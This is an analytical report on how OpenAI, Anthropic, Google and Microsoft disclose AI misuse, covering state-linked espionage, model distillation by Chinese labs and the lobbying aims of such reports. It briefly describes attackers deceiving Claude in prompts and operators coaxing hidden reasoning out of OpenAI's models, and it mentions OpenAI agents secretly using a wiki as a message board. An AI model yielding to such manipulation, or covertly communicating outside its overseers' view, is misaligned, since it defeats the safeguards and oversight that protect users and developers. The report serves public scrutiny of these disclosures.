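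In November, Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state in its report, but in December Graham told the committee that the sponsor was the Chinese Communist Party. The party controls the state, but the opening statement contained no new evidence about who had given the orders.

Graham also asked for stronger channels, like those in critical infrastructure sectors, for AI companies and the US government to share indicators of misuse. In a later written answer, Graham urged Congress to set up formal ones. The request suggests that Anthropic had found the existing arrangements inadequate. Graham also made other requests, including tighter controls on chip exports, so such disclosures may also serve a company's policy aims.

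### How the companies' reports compare

OpenAI and Microsoft first jointly disclosed state-linked account abuse in February 2024. They described five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia, and closed the groups' accounts. The groups had mostly used the models for research, translation and simple coding, and the companies thought the models had helped them only modestly. Microsoft had been tracking all five groups for years, so it could link accounts to them that OpenAI might not have recognized on its own.

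Like Microsoft, Google sells email, cloud computing and security services, and can follow a hacker through all of them. In January 2025 it reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, and that Iranian groups used them most. Later that year it described malware that queries an AI model while it runs, including a program that Russian hackers had used against Ukraine.

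OpenAI and Anthropic see less of what happens outside their models but much more of the planning. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on hackers who were reaching their targets through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking group that used the same method to target Ukrainian officials and drone makers, among others. Anthropic linked the group to one that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also reported that the group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware when they had.

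OpenAI's February 2026 report contains seven cases. Two are scams run from Cambodia, and one is a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The other four have likely or established links to China or Russia, though not always to their governments. The most revealing case involves a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to improve the wording of a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched the web for the hashtags in the progress report and found them on several sites, in posts that hardly anyone had read.

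Anthropic's September 2026 report, which Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dates to 10 September, is much larger. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some cases were months old when they became public. At least a dozen cases involve people whom the company connects to a government. Many of these people were doing routine office work, such as compiling daily briefings on dissidents or files on religious leaders. "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus," Klein said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

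| Report | Cases | States linked to cases | Public indicators | Sharing with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, February 2024 | 5 groups | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | None | No specific referral |
| Google, January 2025 | Groups from more than 20 countries | Mainly Iran, China, North Korea, Russia | None | General statement about law enforcement |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1 | China | None; some shared privately | "Relevant authorities", unnamed |
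| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | China, Russia | No list; some websites and hashtags | General commitment, in the scam cases only |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 39 labelled groups, plus 5 biology cases | China, Iran, Russia, Mali, United Arab Emirates | Yes, for many cases | General statement; 3 cases mention government authorities |

The case counts can't be used to measure how much abuse there is. Seven of the 39 groups in Anthropic's latest report were included for copying its models, and others are ordinary criminals. The company also chose cases that were notable or new rather than typical. A separate set of Anthropic's data covers 832 accounts, two-thirds of which used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. When Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to institutions of adversarial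 states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Using Claude from a blocked country breaks the company's rules but isn't necessarily espionage.

Anthropic's attributions improved between the two reports. In September 2026 it often stated its confidence and distinguished officials from contractors. For instance, it had low confidence that a user trying to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and high confidence that United Arab Emirates officials were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. It also concluded that some Russian developers of attack drones were freelancers, although they claimed to have Ministry of Defence funding. Publishing that less alarming conclusion suggests that Anthropic wasn't only seeking headlines.

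It also published far more indicators, including network addresses, web domains and malware names. Anthropic hasn't said whether the 2025 complaints had anything to do with this. Some of the lists are less useful than their titles suggest. For the Chinese office that kept files on religious leaders, the indicators include categories of target and state-security jargon. Another AI company could use these to spot similar customers, but a firewall can't filter for them. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of countries and institutions because the people involved were working scientists who might not have intended any harm.

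The reports have improved much less on contact with government. Anthropic repeats that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", and it mentions government authorities specifically in three cases. These involved data thefts by suspected members of a criminal network, the service that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and a user linked to Iran who was compiling advice on how to target US naval forces. Anthropic didn't name the agency it told in any of these cases.

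OpenAI's report is vaguer still, even where an American agency would have an obvious interest. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described operators who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident who apparently lived in the United States. In another case, users who were probably in China drafted emails offering well-paid consulting work to state officials and policy analysts in the US. OpenAI thought the approach resembled recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, but it couldn't tell whether anyone had sent the emails. The FBI could have found out by asking the addressees. OpenAI may well have passed on their names, but it didn't mention doing so.

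## What have developers reported about the copying of their models?

Developers have been far more open about Chinese companies that copy their models than about break-ins or spies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described adversarial distillation to Congress or the public at least six times between February and September 2026. They usually gave a count, and they named a company in five of the six cases.

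The copying breaches the terms customers accept but doesn't involve a break-in, and it isn't obvious which law it breaks. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that it is an open question whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, though the use of false credentials might support a charge of unauthorised access.

But distillation is also the least embarrassing thing a developer can report. A company that admits to a break-in admits that its security failed, which OpenAI was in no hurry to do in 2023. A company that complains of distillation tells its customers that rivals will cheat to get its model's answers. It has no stolen customer data to explain, and most of the evidence is in its own logs. It also can't solve the problem alone, because resellers replace banned accounts within hours. It needs help from competitors, cloud companies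 and government, so it has to tell them something. (Several of the documents also ask for particular policies.)

### Where the Chinese state comes in

The copiers are commercial companies, so anyone who treats distillation as state activity has to argue that they are linked to the state. The usual argument is about how the models are used after the copying. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and a statement by US officials that DeepSeek has willingly supported military and intelligence operations. CNAS adds that the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered system. If copied abilities end up in such systems, the US government has a reason to care, regardless of who ordered the copying.

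The contracts are weaker evidence than they look, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and an army can build on them without the company's help. If the officials' statement is right, the company does have a relationship with the state, but a company that works for its country's army can still copy a foreign rival for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What each developer disclosed

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently connected with the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon afterwards, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

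On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, and had got around OpenAI's access restrictions by using intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also described activity by other Chinese model companies and by university laboratories (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Bloomberg obtained the memo, and the accusation was in the news within a day.

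Google published its own findings on the same date. It described a single campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models, meaning the steps a model works through before it answers. Google did not say who was responsible.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that three companies had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an exchange being a prompt and the model's reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, but DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1 percent.

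Anthropic also gave grounds for each attribution, which it had not done in its report on Chinese hackers three months earlier. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers at the company. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched the company's published product plans, and Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

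These are good grounds for naming a company, and Anthropic sensibly claimed high confidence about the laboratories rather than about the Chinese state. But it wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available", which overstates what the post provides. The post describes the types of evidence and paraphrases one prompt, but contains no addresses or account details that an outsider could check. Anthropic said it was sharing such indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", the same phrase it had used in November.

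Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. It blamed operators linked to Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic wrote the letter five days after that period ended, much faster than its usual publication schedule. The public found out two weeks later, when reporters saw the letter.

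By September the figure for Alibaba was much larger. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to the company between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with the one in the letter to two senators, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. Since the letter's count stopped on 5 June, either the campaign grew several times larger over the following eight weeks or Anthropic went back and found traffic it had missed. Either way, the campaign apparently continued after the letter. In its September report, Anthropic blamed seven Chinese laboratories in all, including Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

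OpenAI published its most detailed account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The operators wanted the models' reasoning, which OpenAI hides because a competitor could train on it. They manipulated the models into repeating the hidden material in a readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

OpenAI first saw a little of this activity at the start of July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully stopped the campaign, it had linked over 15,000 users to the wider activity. It wasn't sure that all of them belonged together, but it attributed a core group to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical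 evidence for this attribution and told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. Those reasons may apply to the details, but Anthropic had described its own grounds in general terms without obviously helping anyone evade detection.

OpenAI waited two months to publish. The delay is easy to defend in this case, because the weakness also existed in other companies' models and outside researchers had independently reported something similar in August. An earlier announcement could have led to more copying.

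| Report | Recipient | Accused | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 12 February 2026 | House China committee | DeepSeek, among others | Mainly a description of methods |
| Google, 12 February 2026 | Public | Nobody named | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Anthropic, 23 February 2026 | Public; indicators to companies and authorities | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
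| Anthropic, 10 June 2026 | Senate Banking Committee | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, about 25,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Public | Seven laboratories | 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone |
| OpenAI, 30 September 2026 | Public; Frontier Model Forum | Moonshot, for a core group | 16,000 requests in two days; over 15,000 users in all |

OpenAI and Anthropic executives have also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation from China, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. The two companies have therefore told several congressional committees about copying, but they barely mention the FBI or the intelligence agencies in their own accounts. Those agencies clearly received information from somebody, since they issued a joint advisory on distillation in September.

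China's Ministry of Commerce responded to that advisory the next day, saying the accusations had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, but the developers are complaining about fake accounts and the collection of outputs without permission. A better reply is that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. Just Security accepts that any serious discussion must address this charge of hypocrisy. The charge affects how much sympathy the developers deserve, but not whether their facts are right.

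### Why each company sees only a fragment

A laboratory that wanted 300,000 worked solutions to programming problems could send a third of the requests to OpenAI directly, a third to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud and a third to Claude on Amazon's. Each host would see 100,000 requests from thousands of accounts, mixed with requests from real programmers. None would see all 300,000, and OpenAI and Anthropic might see very little of the traffic on the Microsoft and Amazon clouds.

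OpenAI's figures from July show how few requests each account can send. The 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days, an average of four each. Someone asking for help with a homework problem could easily send more. The accounts looked suspicious only once OpenAI had noticed that thousands of them were asking for the same thing in similar ways, and a company that received a tenth of the requests might not have noticed.

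Some of the splitting is innocent. CNAS describes token mixers, such as OpenRouter, which give a customer one connection to many companies' models and pass each request to whichever is cheapest or best for the task. The company running the model may see the mixer's credentials instead of the customer's. The mixer's operator knows who the customer is but has no duty to tell anyone. Free software does the same job on a customer's own computer, and then no third party knows.

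The companies that hold the missing information don't all have the same incentive to detect copying. A developer loses its lead if a competitor copies its model. The big cloud companies have less at stake, because they earn money from whichever model customers choose, and they also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. A cloud company that searched all its customers' prompts for signs of copying would also upset many of them, including banks and hospitals.

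Developers can combine some of the fragments by sharing information. In February, Anthropic said that industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms had helped with some of its attributions. On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, published a guide to the methods. According to the Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), each of these methods also has harmless uses. A teacher may want a model to show its reasoning, and a software company may want it to grade another program's answers. A single prompt is therefore seldom enough to establish copying, and a match between two companies' logs is much stronger evidence.

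On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The report cited people familiar with the arrangement. OpenAI later said it had shared information about the July campaign with groups including the Forum. Such a warning can help a competitor fix the same weakness before anyone exploits it, which a list of banned accounts cannot do.

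When CNAS reviewed the arrangement in June, its members did not include Elon Musk's xAI or the token mixers, which could often identify the customer behind a request. Lawyers also slow the exchange because it is unclear how far competition law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers, allow companies to share these signals. The Forum connects companies only with one another, so members could work out who was copying them without the FBI learning of it, unless one of them made a separate referral.

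### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, measure the amount of training material more closely than exchanges do. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, estimated how many tokens Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained. CNAS gives his estimate as 150 to 400 billion.

Dividing the estimated number of tokens by the number of exchanges gives an average of about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or very roughly 7,000 to 19,000 English words. That is very long for a chat but plausible for programming work in which the model reads files, runs code and reasons between steps. Such work was a main target of MiniMax and Moonshot, which accounted for 99 percent of the traffic. If the average exchange was only 1,000 tokens long, the total falls to 16 billion tokens. Anthropic could resolve this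 uncertainty by publishing the number of tokens along with the number of exchanges.

CNAS compares the estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research group, thinks DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training, in which the model imitated good worked examples. CNAS writes that the copied material would be larger "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among three companies. An equal division would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is roughly one order of magnitude. But the actual division was far from equal. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. The comparison is sound for MiniMax, whose exchanges come to 120 billion tokens or more.

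DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing. Some copying also leaves no suspicious traffic to count. According to ClawBeat, some campaigns bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, so the original requests came from ordinary users asking ordinary questions.

Token counts are still a poor measure of what the copier gained. A short verdict from Claude on whether a difficult program works may teach a model more than pages of explanation, and a laboratory may throw away most of what it collects. According to CNAS, a proper measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without, and comparing the results. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the company's private training data, and the copied data is scattered among several American hosts.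 Repeating a full training run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The results might soon be out of date, because the copiers keep changing what they use the American models for.

Test scores are also inconclusive about copying. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. One would expect this whether Chinese companies had copied the skills that are easiest to copy or had used their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

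CNAS nevertheless thinks the gain must be substantial, because it would be surprising for successful companies in a competitive market to spend so much effort on something useless. It also cites Chinese engineers who describe the practice as common, and limited tests by Epoch AI in which distillation clearly improved models' scores on particular benchmarks. This is good evidence that there is some gain, but not of how large it is, since a company would use a cheap method even if it saved only a few months. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. That may be true, but counts of 16 million or 151 million exchanges can't establish it.

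The developers could narrow the range themselves. Anthropic has logs of the prompts it attributed to MiniMax and of Claude's answers, and MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all release models that anyone can download. Anthropic could train one that predates the copying on the logged exchanges and publish how much it improved. The downloaded model wouldn't be the exact one the copier started from, and the result would cover only the copying that Anthropic caught. But it would measure capability, which none of the six disclosures does.

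## Are these disclosures also lobbying?

Anthropic's February 2026 post accusing three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude put a section on US export controls before its findings. These controls limit which advanced chips American companies may sell to China, which holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In the same document, the company therefore reported misconduct and supported a policy that helps its own business.

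Critics think this is typical. Put together from several people's complaints, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI developers mainly report misconduct by their rivals or by adversaries of the United States.
2. They publish these reports close to policy decisions.
3. They attach requests, such as tighter chip controls, action against Chinese models or federal support for the industry.
4. So readers should treat the reports as advocacy.

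The premises are mostly true. The conclusion is only half right, because a company can publish a true report for selfish reasons.

### Whom do the companies accuse?

All the laboratories that OpenAI and Anthropic named as copiers in 2026 are Chinese, and most of the governments in the two companies' reports on account abuse are American adversaries. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, described Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, described accounts in Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

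One exception is OpenAI's reporting on romance and investment scams, including one whose operators approached American medical workers by replying to their posts about golf. It's hard to see what policy OpenAI could have been promoting with these reports. In another exception, Anthropic's September 2026 report blamed officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood.

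The companies' own rules explain part of the imbalance. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so a Chinese official who uses ChatGPT to summarise news about dissidents breaks the rules just by logging in. An official in a country where ChatGPT is available can do the same work through an ordinary account, and investigators may never notice. The companies would probably report more Chinese cases than French ones even if they had no interest in politics.

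### Did they time the reports?

Several disclosures came out close to political events that they could influence or that could draw attention to them.

| Disclosure | Nearby event |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's espionage report, 13 November 2025 | Anthropic testifies to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December and to a House committee on 17 December |
| Anthropic's post on copying, 23 February 2026 | The Trump administration relaxes its policy on chip sales to China in January |
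| Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, 10 June 2026 | The committee that received the letter holds a hearing on AI on 11 June |
| OpenAI's data-centre report, 10 June 2026 | Axios reports on 5 June that industry groups blame China for opposition to data centres |

The Alibaba letter is the disclosure that most suggests lobbying. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* dates it to 10 June. The next day the Senate Banking Committee, whose two leading members had received the letter, heard from David Feith, a former National Security Council official. His testimony focused on competition with China and the importance of export controls (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*). The hearing may well have served as a deadline, which would explain why Anthropic wrote so soon after the copying it described.

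Anthropic's espionage report led to the December hearing, so the company can't have timed the report for it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), members cited the report when they asked Anthropic to appear.

Anthropic's February post reads like a contribution to the argument about chip exports. In January, as Just Security explains, the administration had switched from presuming it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers to deciding case by case. Anthropic complained in the post that people wrongly took Chinese progress as evidence that export controls don't work. But the company had long supported such controls, and would probably have made the same argument in any other month.

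The fact that a company published a disclosure close to a hearing is generally weak evidence of lobbying, because Congress discusses AI and China so often that almost any publication date will be near one of those discussions. It would be stronger evidence if the company had finished the report earlier and held it until a useful moment, but outsiders can't check this unless the company says when it finished its investigation.

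### What do they ask for?

Anthropic's main request, controls on advanced chips, has hardly changed. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee nineteen days after the espionage report (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The first of his four recommendations was "stringent controls on AI Chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. In February, Anthropic wrote that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls". In June, its head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond to the Alibaba campaign with "export controls on advanced American compute", according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

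OpenAI's requests are more scattered. Its February memo to the House committee on competition with China is known for its accusations against DeepSeek, but its title, cited in Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the same committee, refers to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The OpenAI proposals on copying that Just Security describes are fairly modest, such as sharing intelligence and developing best practices for defence.

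OpenAI has used much the same language to ask for other things. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI's wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025) quotes a letter in which OpenAI wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and asked for abundant energy and modern grids to support "democratic AI leadership". In another letter, to the leaders of both parties in Congress, OpenAI presented computing power as "a matter of national security" and warned what adversaries could do with advanced AI. When the White House was drafting its AI plan in March 2025, OpenAI introduced its proposals by describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI's threat report from that autumn, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), links to those proposals.

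A company doesn't always need to ask for government action itself. OpenAI asked for no law in its June report on data centres, though it called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. Within five days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, discussed the report alongside congressional demands for inquiries. Senator Tom Cotton wanted the Justice Department to investigate China-linked propagandists who were trying to turn Americans against data centres, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, had written to the administration about similar concerns. A day after OpenAI's February memo, FDD called for a stronger NIST in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

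### The critics

When Anthropic published its espionage report, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. LeCun accused them of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing models openly.

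LeCun's theory doesn't fit the case very well. The attackers used Claude, a closed model that Anthropic runs on servers it controls, and got it to help them by lying in their prompts. That makes the case a weak example for a company that wants Congress to ban open models. The report could still have served Anthropic by advertising Claude's abilities or by supporting the argument for AI regulation generally.

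On 14 October 2025, a month before Anthropic published its espionage report, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was complaining about state AI laws and can't have been judging the report's evidence, which Anthropic hadn't yet published. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

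OpenAI's data-centre report met similar suspicion. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had quoted industry groups making much the same accusation, and opponents who replied that the industry was using China as a bogeyman. TechSpot objected that OpenAI described the accounts as having "claimed" that data centres raise electricity prices, although prices near some of them have risen sharply. OpenAI needs many data centres, so it would benefit if people associated complaints about electricity prices with Chinese propaganda.

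The complaint about OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot, which Johnson made, is simply that it came without evidence.

### The companies' side

A company that bans thousands of fake accounts and sees new ones appear within hours will naturally form a view about what the government should do, and it would be strange to hide it. People who don't sell AI models have drawn harsher conclusions from the same facts. Writing in Just Security, some have called for trade restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, followed by full financial sanctions if the copying continues.

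Publishing evidence can also damage defences. If OpenAI revealed which detail had connected an account to Moonshot, the next copier would change it. This is a good reason to withhold a payment record or a network address, but not to withhold every ground for an accusation, as Anthropic's February post showed.

Disclosure can also worry investors. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market flotations, told Osmonbekov that the Alibaba campaign might make Anthropic look strategically important to investors, but that they would probably worry more about whether its profits could last. The companies also don't always blame China when they have the chance. When Trump administration officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Axios' *White House draws new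 AI line on China* also quotes Brockman calling distillation "definitely a technical issue", which does not help make a case for sanctions.

### Truth, motive and policy

The two sides often answer different questions: whether the claim is true, whether the company selected or timed it for effect, and whether the proposed policy follows from it. LeCun inferred from a suspicious motive that the study was dubious. Politicians tend to make the opposite mistake and accept whatever policy came with a report because the report is true.

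Anthropic's case for chip controls shows why a disclosure's accuracy, the developer's interest in publishing it, and the policy it supports should be judged separately. Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories copied Claude is probably true, and US agencies later made similar accusations. The company also had an obvious interest in publishing the claim. But the policy still needs its own argument. Anthropic argues that large-scale copying "requires access to advanced chips", so restricting chips limits both ordinary training and copying.

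Collecting Claude's answers takes hardly any of the copier's own computing power, because Claude runs on servers in someone else's data centre. Anthropic is right that the copier then needs chips to train its own model on those answers. This takes a lot of computing when a laboratory uses Claude to generate or grade tasks and then trains its model on them by trial and error. But Anthropic also wrote that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities at a fraction of the usual cost. If so, a laboratory short of chips has more reason to copy, and tighter chip controls might increase the copying they are supposed to limit.

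The existing controls don't cover the copying itself. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Osmonbekov. (An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model.) Wolf mentioned the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend controls to some uses of American technology through the cloud. The bill addresses the copying more directly than a limit on chip sales, though a reseller with stolen identities would presumably ignore it.

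Chip controls make more sense as a punishment. Just Security wants the Commerce Department to put the three laboratories on its Entity List, so that American exports to them would need a licence, which would be refused by default. The aim is to penalise copying, which now has almost no consequences for the copier. Just Security concedes that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and that some listed firms have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. Uren (2026) is blunter about the limits of American action in its title, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

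How much the policy would achieve also depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. In testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan described designs that Chinese laboratories had developed themselves. One from DeepSeek reduces the computing and memory a model needs, and other Chinese laboratories have adopted it. Another, from Moonshot, handles very long documents efficiently. A laboratory is unlikely to get such designs by collecting Claude's answers to programming questions. Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" allows for this, but a politician who hears that China reached the frontier by copying will expect too much from a ban on copying.

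The evidence supports the policy even less well in the data-centre case. OpenAI is probably right that the accounts existed and that people in China ran them. But Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quotes its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, telling reporters, "The debate existed already." WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. A Harvard and MIT poll found only 32 percent opposed. Even the lower figure represents tens of millions of people, and hardly anyone engaged with the Chinese posts. Investigating the propagandists may be worthwhile, but OpenAI's report gives no reason to discount what local residents say about their electricity bills.

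### How to test a disclosure

Readers can't see a company's motives, but they can check how much of a report would hold up without trusting the company.

- **Published indicators.** An outsider should be able to compare something in the report with their own records, such as a network address, a hashtag or a screenshot. Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold these, so their absence counts for less than their presence.
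- **Outside confirmation.** This only helps if the other party has its own evidence, and the agencies' September advisory on copying may rest partly on what Anthropic had told them.
- **Embarrassment.** A company that also publishes its own failures is more credible about other people's. In September 2026, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents of its own that were using the site as a message board. Anthropic needed five days to tell senators about Alibaba.
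- **Friendly states.** A company that names only Washington's adversaries may have found nobody else, or may prefer not to say. Anthropic's willingness to name Emirati officials makes its reports on China somewhat easier to believe.

OpenAI's data-centre report was politically convenient, but it is fairly well supported. OpenAI printed screenshots of the posts and several of their hashtags, so readers can look for other posts. It believed that the operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, which is a more limited claim than blaming the Chinese state. OpenAI said it couldn't establish who employed a second group, which had attacked US tariffs and technology policy. X also appears to have suspended a set of related accounts on its own initiative, which gives the report some outside support.

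OpenAI also published facts that weaken the story. ChatGPT had written the propaganda, and it had given one user general advice on storing data for a system to monitor online opinion. OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence operation spreads. The report fails the test of friendly states. It is also weak in one passage, where OpenAI dismissed as "entirely false" some posts saying that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data, but gave readers no way to check.

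OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot is weakly supported. Its post has a section called "Our assessment of attribution", but OpenAI published nothing that would let outsiders test that assessment. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness, which supports OpenAI's account of the method but not its claim about who was responsible. The post is only slightly embarrassing to OpenAI, because the company had already fixed the weakness before publishing. Moonshot is also a rival whose cheaper models are attracting American customers.

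Moonshot may well be guilty. Anthropic had separately traced an earlier campaign to the company and gave its reasons. But an accusation like OpenAI's needs more support than OpenAI's word, because it could help cut a company off from American suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions and the Entity List "will be on the table" for firms that copy American models in this way.

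### Effects on private reports

Public advocacy may also change what companies tell the government privately. There is little direct evidence about this, but the incentives are fairly clear.

A company that wants a new policy has a reason to take its evidence to policymakers. Anthropic sent its letter about Alibaba to the leaders of a committee that oversees export controls. The committee can draft legislation, but it has no power to search a reseller's office. Anthropic may also have told the FBI. The danger is that investigators receive a summary written to persuade senators, which gives the total number of exchanges but omits the payment records.

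The desire for publicity could also delay a referral. An agency that opens an investigation may ask the company to keep quiet, which would force the company to cancel or postpone any prominent report it had planned. Anthropic apparently did not delay for this reason in 2025, since it was already coordinating with authorities during its ten-day investigation.

Officials may also discount a company's warnings. When Anthropic reported the Chinese espionage campaign, the president's AI adviser had just accused it of fear-mongering. An FBI analyst can check a network address regardless of Anthropic's views on chips, but a senior official deciding whether to act on the company's warning might well wonder whether those views influenced it. A company also can't count on getting the policy it asked for. Within days of the Alibaba letter, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's own models,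 according to a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026).

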